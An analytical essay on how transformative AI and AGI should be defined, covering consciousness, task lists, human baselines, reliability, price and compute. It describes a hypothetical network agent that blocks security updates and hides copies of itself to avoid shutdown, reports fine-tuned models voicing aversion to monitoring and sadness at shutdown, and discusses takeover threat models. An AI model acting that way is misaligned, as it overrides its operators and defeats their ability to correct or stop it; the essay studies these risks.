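An argument about AI risk depends on consciousness if any of its steps fails once every mention of experience is deleted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by VanRullen, has used a short version of this test. Someone examines a program and predicts that running it would destroy the human race, then learns that the program would also be conscious. Russell thinks this should not change the prediction.

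The test is more informative when the argument is carelessly made. In the example below, a company gives an AI agent control of its computer network, and a worried employee explains how this could go wrong.

| Step | The employee's version | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | It becomes conscious of itself and works out how the network operates | It models the network accurately, including its own place in it |
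| It pursues some end | It hates taking orders and longs for freedom | Nothing is left, so the step fails |
| It has the opportunity | It is delighted to receive an administrator's password | It has an administrator's password |
| People cannot stop it | It is terrified of shutdown, so it hides copies of itself on other machines | It hides copies of itself on other machines, but the reason is missing |

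The steps about ability and opportunity still hold. The other two need reasons that do not depend on feelings, and Russell supplied some in a reply that MIRI quotes. His main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". If the designers give a system an objective that omits something people care about, the system may sacrifice that thing completely. An agent whose only objective is to keep the network running without interruption might block every security update that requires a restart. It might also copy itself to other machines, because it cannot keep the network running once it is shut down. The employee can make the argument without mentioning hatred or fear, but has to show that the agent would pursue its objective in this way.

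A risk argument that doesn't depend on machines being conscious may still be wrong. The company might give the agent a better objective, or engineers might find the hidden copies. But a critic who doubts that machines can be conscious would need some other reason to reject the argument.

The same procedure works on reassuring arguments. Someone might claim that AI will never harm people because it cannot hate them. Without the reference to hatred, the claim has no support, since a system indifferent to people could also harm them. MIRI compares such a system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

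Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, however the system does it. Their best guess is that today's AI is probably not conscious, though they become less certain every year, and that superintelligence would not need to be. They say their argument does not rely on this guess. They compare consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs but a robot arm does not. The comparison shows that a machine can do a job differently from a body, but it does not show that consciousness is dispensable. Engineers can replace blood with wires and motors because they know what it does for an arm, but nobody knows with similar confidence what consciousness does for a brain. MIRI acknowledges that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as we do.

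### Whether real agency needs experience

In a 2014 essay, Searle argued that a malicious superintelligence would be a danger only if its malice were real, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He accepted that a person could program robots to kill, but he considered it unrealistic that a computer would set out to kill because of its own beliefs and desires, since he thought it could have neither.

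The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, replies that a robot uprising would still be possible even if Searle were right about the Chinese room. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would contain some structure that affects its behaviour as a desire affects a person's. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", after philosophers' zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. A person can develop a desire to wipe out humanity, so the computer could develop a z-desire to do the same.

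He also gives the more ordinary example of chess programs, which adjust how they value positions by playing many fast games against themselves. Such a program might come to value having both its rooks on the c-file, and would then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. Knowing that this is only a z-desire doesn't help its opponent.

Searle's objection matters to a definition of transformative AI only if a lack of consciousness makes systems less capable, in which case they should fail at some tasks. A virtual lawyer without real understanding might handle routine contracts but miss the point of an unusual case, and a test that included unusual cases would reveal this. If the lawyer never failed at anything, it could change the legal profession as much as a conscious one would.

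This reply assumes that the tests are good enough to reveal a lack of understanding. Suppose that lack causes a system to fail at random on one task in 200. A test of 50 tasks would miss the weakness about 78% of the time, and a test of 1,000 tasks less than 1% of the time. Even the longer test might miss it if the failures occurred only in situations the testers had not thought to include.

In some jobs, customers may also value a worker's consciousness for its own sake. A dying patient might want a visitor who actually cares, not a machine that only says the right things, and no performance test could distinguish the two. A definition can handle this by specifying the task by its results, such as whether patients feel less lonely, and treating the preference for a conscious visitor as a limit on adoption. This choice would matter more if the same preference extended to teaching, nursing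 and other large professions.

### How consciousness could affect behaviour

VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions. In his thought experiment, somebody makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. If the system was too weak to threaten humanity before, it still is. He concludes that, as a first approximation, the risk of human extinction rises with a system's intelligence and does not depend on whether it is conscious. He then considers two ways this could be wrong.

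Consciousness might make AI safer by making empathy possible. A system that could share another being's feelings might avoid hurting people even when its instructions allowed it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, says that computers without this capacity are "sociopaths". At least two companies are trying to promote artificial consciousness, partly to reduce the risk of extinction. But VanRullen regards consciousness as necessary but not sufficient for empathy, and notes that humans, who are conscious, have created nuclear weapons and global warming.

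If empathy made systems safer, it would do so by changing how they behave. In the deletion test, "it feels for people and will spare them" becomes "it gives great weight to people's welfare when it chooses what to do". Researchers can look for evidence of that weighting in any system, and a non-conscious system could in principle behave the same way.

Consciousness might also increase the risk, if advanced abilities depend on it. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". Some theories connect consciousness with general reasoning, with monitoring one's own thinking, or with grounding, the connection between words and what a person perceives and does. For instance, a person who hears "chocolate" can recall its smell and taste. If machines needed consciousness for such abilities, developers competing to build more capable systems would eventually have to create it, perhaps without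 realising, and the most dangerous systems would be conscious.

If scientists showed that a virtual professional would have to be conscious, forecasts would change, but there would still be no reason to add consciousness to the definition. A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that consciousness is necessary, and give developers a 40% chance of building a virtual professional by a certain year if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is then 60%, and the finding would lower it to 40%. Once a system has passed the tests, however, it has the ability and meets the definition, regardless of whether consciousness is necessary.

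Training a model to describe itself as conscious can change its other responses. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model then expressed an aversion to having its reasoning monitored, sadness about shutdown, and a desire for autonomy and lasting memory, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, two models with downloadable weights.

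The researchers measured the change without taking a position on whether any of these models was really conscious. The retrained models stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so the result is better evidence about models' statements than about how they would act. "Cooperative" may also be too broad a description. In a related experiment, *When AI Says It Feels* measured several parts of cooperativeness separately, including accuracy when a user pushes an opinion and how readily a model revises an answer, and found that they did not change together across models.

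### When people believe that an AI is conscious

A false belief that an AI is conscious could do harm. VanRullen warns that people could hurt themselves or others for the sake of an AI's supposed interests. The belief is already common enough to cause concern. A contributor to Scientific American recounts in *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* that dozens of ChatGPT users got in touch early in 2025 to ask whether the chatbot was conscious, after it claimed to be "waking up".

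Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Eric Elmoznino fear a larger danger in "Illusions of AI consciousness", a 2025 article in *Science*: people who see AI systems as conscious may give them the goal of preserving themselves, or a legal right to survive. An intelligent system that aims to preserve itself could foresee that people might shut it down, and try to control or get rid of them. A right to survive could also prevent a government from shutting down a dangerous class of systems. Bengio and Elmoznino point out that nuclear disarmament is difficult even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist. The blog post *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes their argument at length.

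Ordinary rights would also have strange effects on software that never dies and can copy itself. In a country with 40 million human voters, a company that ran 60 million copies of one model, each with a vote, would control 60% of the electorate. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend building AI that seems and works more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least until society understands these problems better.

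The blog post supports that recommendation but disputes parts of the reasoning. A system can have a goal of self-preservation without seeming conscious, so changing how AI appears would not remove much of the danger by itself. We also know from people that not every form of self-preservation is dangerous. If a system already has different goals from ours, refusing to protect it might make it less willing to cooperate, and if it were conscious, refusing could be a serious wrong.

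None of this requires a change to the definition, but the deletion test should remove claims about the machine's experience and keep claims about what people believe. It would remove the reason given in "The system is conscious, so nobody may shut it down", but leave intact "Most voters think the system is conscious, so the law forbids its shutdown", which could explain why people cannot stop the system.

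### Harm to the systems themselves

Imagine two AI systems with the same score on every test, one of which suffers while it works. A capability-based definition puts them in the same category, as it should if the aim is to predict their effect on the economy. But someone deciding whether to run a million copies of either system has a strong moral reason to know which one suffers. MIRI makes the same distinction about bears, pointing out that we can predict what a bear will do, and stay out of its way, without knowing whether it is conscious, but that the answer matters to how we ought to treat it.

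Mistakes in either direction could be harmful. VanRullen notes that the remedies conflict, because users who wrongly think a chatbot is conscious need to hear that it only seems so, while people who mistreat a conscious system need to hear that it deserves moral consideration. Choosing the right remedy requires knowing whether a system is conscious, and no one has a reliable way to find out. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes making the problem more manageable by investigating valence, roughly whether a system's states are good or bad for it, without first trying to settle whether the system is conscious.

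## Choosing the tasks, the human comparison and the required reliability

A definition that ignores what a system experiences has to specify what the system must do. Many definitions require "human-level" performance, but that phrase leaves open which tasks count, how many of them the system must do, which people the system is compared with, how reliable the work has to be, and whether one system must do it all.

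The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles emphasize AGI less, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter's wording is still commonly used as a standard. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted it when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare it with Microsoft's wording ("all tasks") and Google's ("most cognitive tasks"). The human in each definition could be the best person at a task, an average person or someone picked at random, as they point out, so the three definitions allow at least nine standards.

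### Which tasks count

The broadest economic definitions cover everything people do for money, including physical work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that would let unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans". Software that could do all office work but could not repair a roof would not qualify. They quote Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as if it described the same thing, but his detailed definition only requires AI to be able to do work that accounts for about half of the world's jobs or wages. If robots improve slowly, AI could meet his definition many years before theirs.

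Limiting the list to economically valuable work leaves out things people do without pay. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposes "Levels of AGI", that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, although both can help someone write a bestseller or run a company. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the broader objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm might replace a worker with software that is cheap and available at any scale, even if the software does not match the worker's cognitive abilities. A system might also match people at tasks nobody pays for.

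This is a good objection to using the charter as a definition of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to a definition of transformative AI, which is supposed to identify systems that could change the economy, among other things. Aguilera Briones accepts that an economic standard may suit a forecast about labour.

The charter doesn't make clear whether physical work counts. Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But a company can stop working on robots without changing its definition of AGI.

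Many definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but should not be required. They do require metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task and knowing when to ask for help. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) ties AGI less closely to the labour market. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and tests ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence. It calls this "human-level" AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

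A remote-only list is narrower in a different way. It leaves out jobs like finding out why a house keeps losing power, which is mostly cognitive work but requires an electrician to be in the house. The list is easy to apply, though, because anyone can ask whether a person could do the job entirely from a computer.

Any list of ordinary work can also miss very important abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define Pandemic AI as AI that could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They note that some strategically important systems could arrive before AGI.

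### A task list that AI itself changes

A definition based on wages and jobs needs to specify a date, because AI changes both. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of work, each earning 1% of all wages. AI learns to do 40 of them so cheaply that employers stop paying people for them, and the workers move into 40 new occupations that AI can't do. AI can now do 40% of the paid work on the original list, but none of the work people are currently paid for. If the definition used the current list, a system that kept taking over jobs might never reach "most economically valuable work", because each job it took over would be removed from the list.

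Karnofsky avoided this by using the jobs of 2016. Aguilera Briones cites a similar threshold from forecasting research, which is met when it becomes feasible to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, even if employers haven't done so. But a fixed list goes out of date. By 2050, a system might qualify by doing jobs that hardly anyone still has, while failing at much of the work people do then.

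Morris and colleagues prefer a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test, which is a concern because Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test questions. But if the list is harder in 2028 than in 2026, nobody can tell from the scores how much a system has improved. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same kinds of task but change the examples. For instance, "Prepare a small firm's tax return" can stay on the list for decades, with a new firm each time.

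### How many of the tasks

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means 51% or 95%. Morris and colleagues use the word too. Their Competent AGI has to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, but they decline to set a percentage. They expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%, since generally intelligent people can't do everything either.

This vagueness has had commercial consequences. Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents that tied a declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but an ordinary product could earn that much without being generally intelligent. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI could apparently decide for itself at first whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies announced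 that an independent panel would verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they agreed on payment terms that no longer depended on technological milestones.

*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the transcript of a podcast interview with one of Anthropic's founders, gives a more precise rule. A machine passes an "economic Turing test" for a role if an employer takes it on for one to three months and then decides to hire it, before learning that it is a machine. Mann, who did not invent the test, would apply it to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. AI would be transformative once it passed for about 50% of jobs, weighted by money. Because the employer doesn't know the candidate is a machine, the test also separates ability from any preference for human staff.

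Mann says the exact threshold doesn't matter much. This is true if AI moves quickly from 40% of the basket to 60%, since any threshold in that range would give nearly the same date. But the threshold does matter if progress slows just short of it, which could happen if AI masters office work long before robots can do physical work.

Requiring every task is clearer than requiring most, and Growiec and colleagues have an economic reason for it. They give an example in which human cognitive work *H* and AI combine into a total cognitive input *S*:

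*S* = (β*H*<sup>ω</sup> + (1 − β)*AI*<sup>ω</sup>)<sup>1/ω</sup>

Here β sets the weight of human work, and ω describes how easily AI can replace it. Suppose β is ½ and there is one unit of human work. If ω is −1, both human work and AI are needed, so raising AI from 1 unit to 100 raises *S* only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of AI can raise it above 2. If ω is 1, AI can fully replace human work, and the same increase raises *S* from 1 to 50.5.

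Growiec and colleagues expect workers' share of income to fall steeply once AI can perform all the *essential* tasks. Their definition requires AI to perform every valuable task, which is more than their argument needs. Their predictions about inequality would hardly change if AI could do everything except, for example, judge dog shows. The same is true of growth, given Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. That distinction also applies to definitions that use wages, because a task can pay very little even when the rest of the economy would stop without it.

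### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the word "most" by giving each of their ten areas a maximum of 10 points and defining AGI as a score of 100%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area of ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
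| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled, but neither model could store new long-term memories. An employee with this problem would arrive every morning with no memory of the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have this severe amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also describe how developers work around such weaknesses, for example by giving a model a very long document to read each time in place of a memory. This can work for a short assignment but becomes expensive and unreliable when a task depends on weeks of experience.

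Equal weights are another questionable choice. The speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, together count for as much as reasoning about new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises uneven performance. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 30, and their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is 18. Fourati calculates a range of means, from the ordinary to the harmonic, and averages the results. By this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% (its score in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' work) to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

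The new figure has its own weakness, because it depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, GPT-5's geometric mean would fall by half, from 16% to 8%, with no change in the model. It would be simpler for a definition to set a minimum for each essential ability as well as an overall score, so that a system with no long-term memory would fail because it missed the minimum for memory.

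### Which people set the standard

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no single human level because people differ so much in their ability at any given cognitive work. Morris and colleagues deal with this with percentiles. Their grid has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

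| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
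| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

The word "skilled" makes a large difference. Suppose that 20 of a town's 1,000 adults can translate Finnish into Portuguese. A program that translated only as well as the worst of them would do better than 98% of the adults. To do better than 99%, it would only have to match the median translator. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

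A standard can be demanding for each task and far more demanding for all of them together. If abilities were independent, only one person in ten billion would be in the top tenth in each of ten fields, which is fewer than one person on Earth. Abilities tend to go together, so such people are more common than that, but still very rare. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no person can do, though a large collection of experts could. Even the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is unusual, since a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, and most people with a university degree have not.

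The charter requires systems to "outperform humans" but doesn't say which humans. Morris and colleagues think it best fits their Exceptional level, the top 1% of skilled adults. That seems too strict for predicting when employers will replace people, because a firm could replace ordinary accountants with an AI system that is only as good as they are. The median professional is a sensible standard for that purpose. Predicting scientific progress may need a higher standard, since one exceptional mathematician can prove a theorem that a thousand competent ones never would.

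A definition should also specify which tools the people in the comparison can use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car: if most drivers already have software that helps them brake and stay in lane, comparing the car with someone who drives without it isn't very informative. But if the people can use the latest AI, every improvement in AI also raises the standard. A lawyer with an excellent AI assistant might always be slightly better than the assistant alone, in which case the assistant would never qualify. A definition could solve this by fixing a date for the tools as well as the tasks.

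### How reliable the work must be

Morris and colleagues reject Agüera y Arcas's view that early language models were already AGI. They argue that breadth is not enough if a model writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably correct, and they quote the AI researcher Gary Marcus, whose definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to a human's.

"The system does 95% of the work" can describe two different systems. One always fails at the same 5 tasks in every 100, so an employer can give those tasks to a person and let the system do the rest unaided. The other has a 5% chance of failing at any task. Nobody knows in advance which of its answers will be wrong, so someone has to check them all, and the system is not really working unaided.

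Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of its projects. At 99% per step, it will finish 82%, and at 99.9%, about 98%. A fair definition would compare these figures with a human worker's success on the same projects, since people make mistakes too and often catch them before they do harm.

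Retries can make a system look more reliable than it is. Mann recommends starting again when a model fails, because a new attempt often succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time. This helps a programmer who can run the code and see whether it works, but not a patient who can't tell which of three different diagnoses is right. A test should count several attempts as a success only if the system can choose the right one by itself.

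The number of errors matters less than their total cost. Suppose a clerk makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 invoices, each costing $50 to correct, while an AI system makes 2, each costing $5,000 because it pays the wrong company. The clerk's mistakes cost $1,000 and the system's mistakes cost $10,000.

Mann's test partly addresses this, since an employer who has watched an agent for three months will have noticed its ordinary faults. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a system makes a ruinous mistake once a year on average, at random, it has about a 92% chance of completing a one-month trial without one.

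Results also depend on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but thought it might only be Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write instructions that got its best work. If a definition is about replacing workers, the test should use the instructions an ordinary manager would give.

### One system or a collection

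The charter refers to "systems" and Growiec and colleagues refer to a "suite" of algorithms, so both definitions allow many programs to share the work. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "an AI", and a system has to do well in all ten areas to reach 100%.

Allowing a collection makes sense if the aim is to predict economic effects. An employer with a hundred kinds of job to fill would save as much with a hundred specialised programs as with one general program. Karnofsky's PASTA, the collection of AIs that would automate science, relies on the same idea. But a collection of narrow programs can do only what its developers prepared it for. If a new occupation appears, a general system might learn it as a new employee would, while someone would have to build another program for the collection.

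A collection also needs something to divide up the work and pass it between programs. If a human manager has to do this, the collection isn't working unaided. A definition that allows collections can deal with both problems by requiring AI to do the coordination and including some tasks the developers have never seen.

It is not always obvious what counts as part of a single system. A model that looks up facts with a search engine will make fewer errors than one that relies on what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such tools as a way of hiding weak memory, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure the model's own cognitive abilities. It makes more sense to allow the tools when measuring how well a system does a job, since human lawyers also look things up in a library.

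### How well the definitions settle disputes

Aguilera Briones compares families of definitions by asking whether independent judges could use them to decide if a particular system is AGI, and rates one example from each family on five criteria. These are whether the definition provides a clear test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps the same meaning over time.

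| Family and example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: a composite of common claims that AI beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels: Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests: Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
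| Learning efficiency: François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, gets a low rating for providing a test and no other ratings. The charter gets only a partial rating for comparison because it implies a comparison with human workers but doesn't specify their occupation, quality or cost. It also gets a partial rating for autonomy because it says "highly autonomous" without giving a checkable condition.

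Aguilera Briones then applies the families to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could succeed under the performance family if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires all ten abilities.

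The ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters have not yet tried the method. At least one rating looks generous, because Hendrycks and colleagues receive a "high" for providing a clear test although they expect different people to reach their own estimates of a system's score. The ratings also concern public verdicts about AGI, and someone forecasting AI's effect on employment might reasonably prefer the charter, with a percentage and a date added, to a better-specified test of memory and reaction time.

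### A system that does 95% of remote work

Suppose a single system can do 95% of remote work, measured by pay, as well as the median professional in each job. It costs no more than the people it would replace, but it has no robot body, so it can't do jobs that require one.

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified American occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs met this condition. These jobs usually pay more, so they accounted for 46% of all wages. The system therefore covers 95% of 46%, or about 44% of American wages. It also covers about 35% of jobs if the missing 5% is spread evenly.

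| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's "virtual professional" | Yes | It can do nearly everything a professional does from a computer |
| Karnofsky's description of work (2016) | No, on American figures | It covers 35% of jobs and 44% of wages, and needs more than half of one or the other |
| OpenAI's charter | No, if physical work counts | It covers less than half of paid work. If only remote work counts, the answer depends on whether matching the median professional is enough to "outperform humans" |
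| Levels of AGI | Yes, as Competent AGI, if it can also learn new skills | It matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive work, but is not at the Expert level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown | Success at work doesn't give a score for each ability. If it relies on written notes because it can't store memories, it can't reach 100% |
| Mann's test | No | It could be hired for 44% of jobs by value, and needs about 50% |
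| Growiec and colleagues | No | It can't do physical work and is no better than a typical professional |
| Keep the Future Human's "full" AGI | No | It performs at a professional level, below that of top experts |

Even a perfect system that could do only fully remote jobs would miss a requirement of half of American wages, because those jobs account for only 46% of wages. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home, so the true shares of jobs and wages may be lower. Karnofsky's definition also concerns the whole world. When Dingel and Neiman extended their classification to 85 other countries, they found that poorer economies had a smaller share of jobs that people could do at home.

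The result could change if the definition counted tasks instead of whole jobs. A nurse can't work from home but spends part of each shift on records, and a builder prepares estimates. Jobs that people can't do entirely from home account for the other 54% of American wages. If about 12% of that pay is for desk work, and the system can do 95% of that work, the share of all wages paid for work it can do rises from 44% to about half.

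The opposite problem arises if the system can do 95% of the tasks in every remote job but can't finish any job alone. It would cover 44% of wages by task, but no employer could replace a whole worker with it, and it would score zero on Mann's test. Anyone who defines transformative AI by a share of wages should therefore specify whether they are counting whole jobs or separate tasks, and if tasks, how they divide a salary among them.

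## Adding the price and counting the copies that hardware can run

A system able to do half of the world's paid work would replace few people if it cost ten times as much as they do. Karnofsky's 2016 description of ordinary work therefore required rough price parity, which AI reaches when it does a task for no more than a human would cost.

The price also affects how large the change can be. At $2,000 an hour, few people would use a virtual accountant, even if it were as good as a human one. At $5 an hour, it amounts to a new supply of accountants, limited mainly by the number of chips available to run it. So anyone who puts a price in a definition also needs a rough estimate of how many copies the hardware can run at that price.

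### What to include in the price

The price that matters is the full cost of a finished task, including failed attempts and the time spent checking results. Suppose each attempt costs $5 in computing and succeeds half the time, and checking each result takes $20 worth of someone's time. A firm will need two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $50. If the model improves until 90% of attempts succeed, the cost falls to about $28, even though the price of computing hasn't changed.

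The comparison must also specify whose wage it uses. An AI bookkeeper at $5 an hour is cheaper than a bookkeeper in Zurich but more expensive than one in a country where people do the work for $3. A fixed threshold, such as $25 an hour, is easier to test, but a system could meet it and still cost more than millions of the people it would have to replace. Wages also change. If cheap software pushed bookkeepers' pay down to $4, the $5 system would become more expensive than they are, even if it worked as well as before. As with the list of tasks, fixing a year avoids this problem, provided the wages are adjusted for inflation.

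Price matters less when people could not do the work in time at any wage. A government facing an epidemic would pay more than the salaries of a hundred biologists for a system that designed a vaccine in a day. Karnofsky's descriptions of automated science and technologies such as surveillance don't include a price, which seems right for cases like this.

### Why one trained model can do the work of many

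A developer trains a model once and then copies it, whereas a medical school has to teach every doctor separately. Epoch AI points out that companies train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. A developer with 50,000 chips and a model that needs 50 could run 1,000 instances as soon as training ended.

Each instance can also serve many users at once. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce the next token, the chips have to read the model's numbers from memory. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has a trillion of these numbers, which take up about 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read them once and produce tokens for hundreds of users. The number of instances is therefore a poor guide to how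 much work gets done, and it is more useful to count the human workloads the chips can handle.

This is why deep learning matters to the definition. Copies of a human-level machine would not necessarily be cheap to run. If running one for a year took as much computation as creating it, a developer who could barely afford to create one could run only one, which would add a single worker to the world.

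Extra chips can raise output in two ways, because a developer can use them to run more copies or to train a better model. Epoch AI combines the two in a formula:

output ∝ *I* × *T*<sup>c</sup>

Here *I* is the compute for running the model, *T* is the compute for training it, and *c* measures how well training can substitute for running. If *c* is 1, a model trained with ten times the compute needs a tenth of the running compute to produce the same output. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling *I* alone doubles output, and doubling both *I* and *T* quadruples it. A human workforce also benefits from new ideas, but nobody can copy its best-trained member.

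The formula has limits. Developers can usually trade training compute for running compute only over a few factors of ten, and for any task, more training eventually stops helping. The formula also leaves out prices, which tend to fall as output rises, so four times as many tax returns would not be worth four times as much.

### Karnofsky's 300 million years of work

Karnofsky applied this argument to human-level AI in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his own blog. He imagined a single system much like Cotra's virtual professional, arriving around 2036. Using the framework of her draft report, he assumed that it would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second to run. Then:

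10<sup>30</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this is about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky used this figure to argue that AI could threaten humanity through numbers alone, without being superintelligent.

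The result is an amount of work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the chips must be faster, and they could run about 1.2 billion. The copies also run without breaks, while a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 1.4 billion years to put in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Karnofsky's comparison with the human population is therefore cautious in this respect.

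Karnofsky's calculation is less cautious about the compute needed to run the system. It assumes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, a tenth of the report's central estimate. At the central estimate, the same training compute would be enough for only 30 million years of work, or 3 million if the system also had to reason ten times longer over each task. Karnofsky noted that using the report's central assumptions throughout would have given a higher total, but this is because they also make the training run much larger.

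In this calculation, the more computation it takes to create human-level AI, the more copies its creator can run on the day it is finished. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. If a run of that size had produced a human-level system that needed 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the same compute would have supplied only about 160,000 years of work. Developers could have run more copies than that compute allows, because they own or rent more chips than they use for any one training run. But the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's estimate depend on human-level AI needing a very large amount of compute to train.

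### Epoch AI's digital workers

Forecasters can also start from existing chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many GPT-5 "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could run.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day, in two ways. OpenAI seemed to have enough chips to perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day for its users, and each token probably took 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, which implies between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate used the number of messages ChatGPT sent, about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for business customers who connect to the model directly, this comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion.

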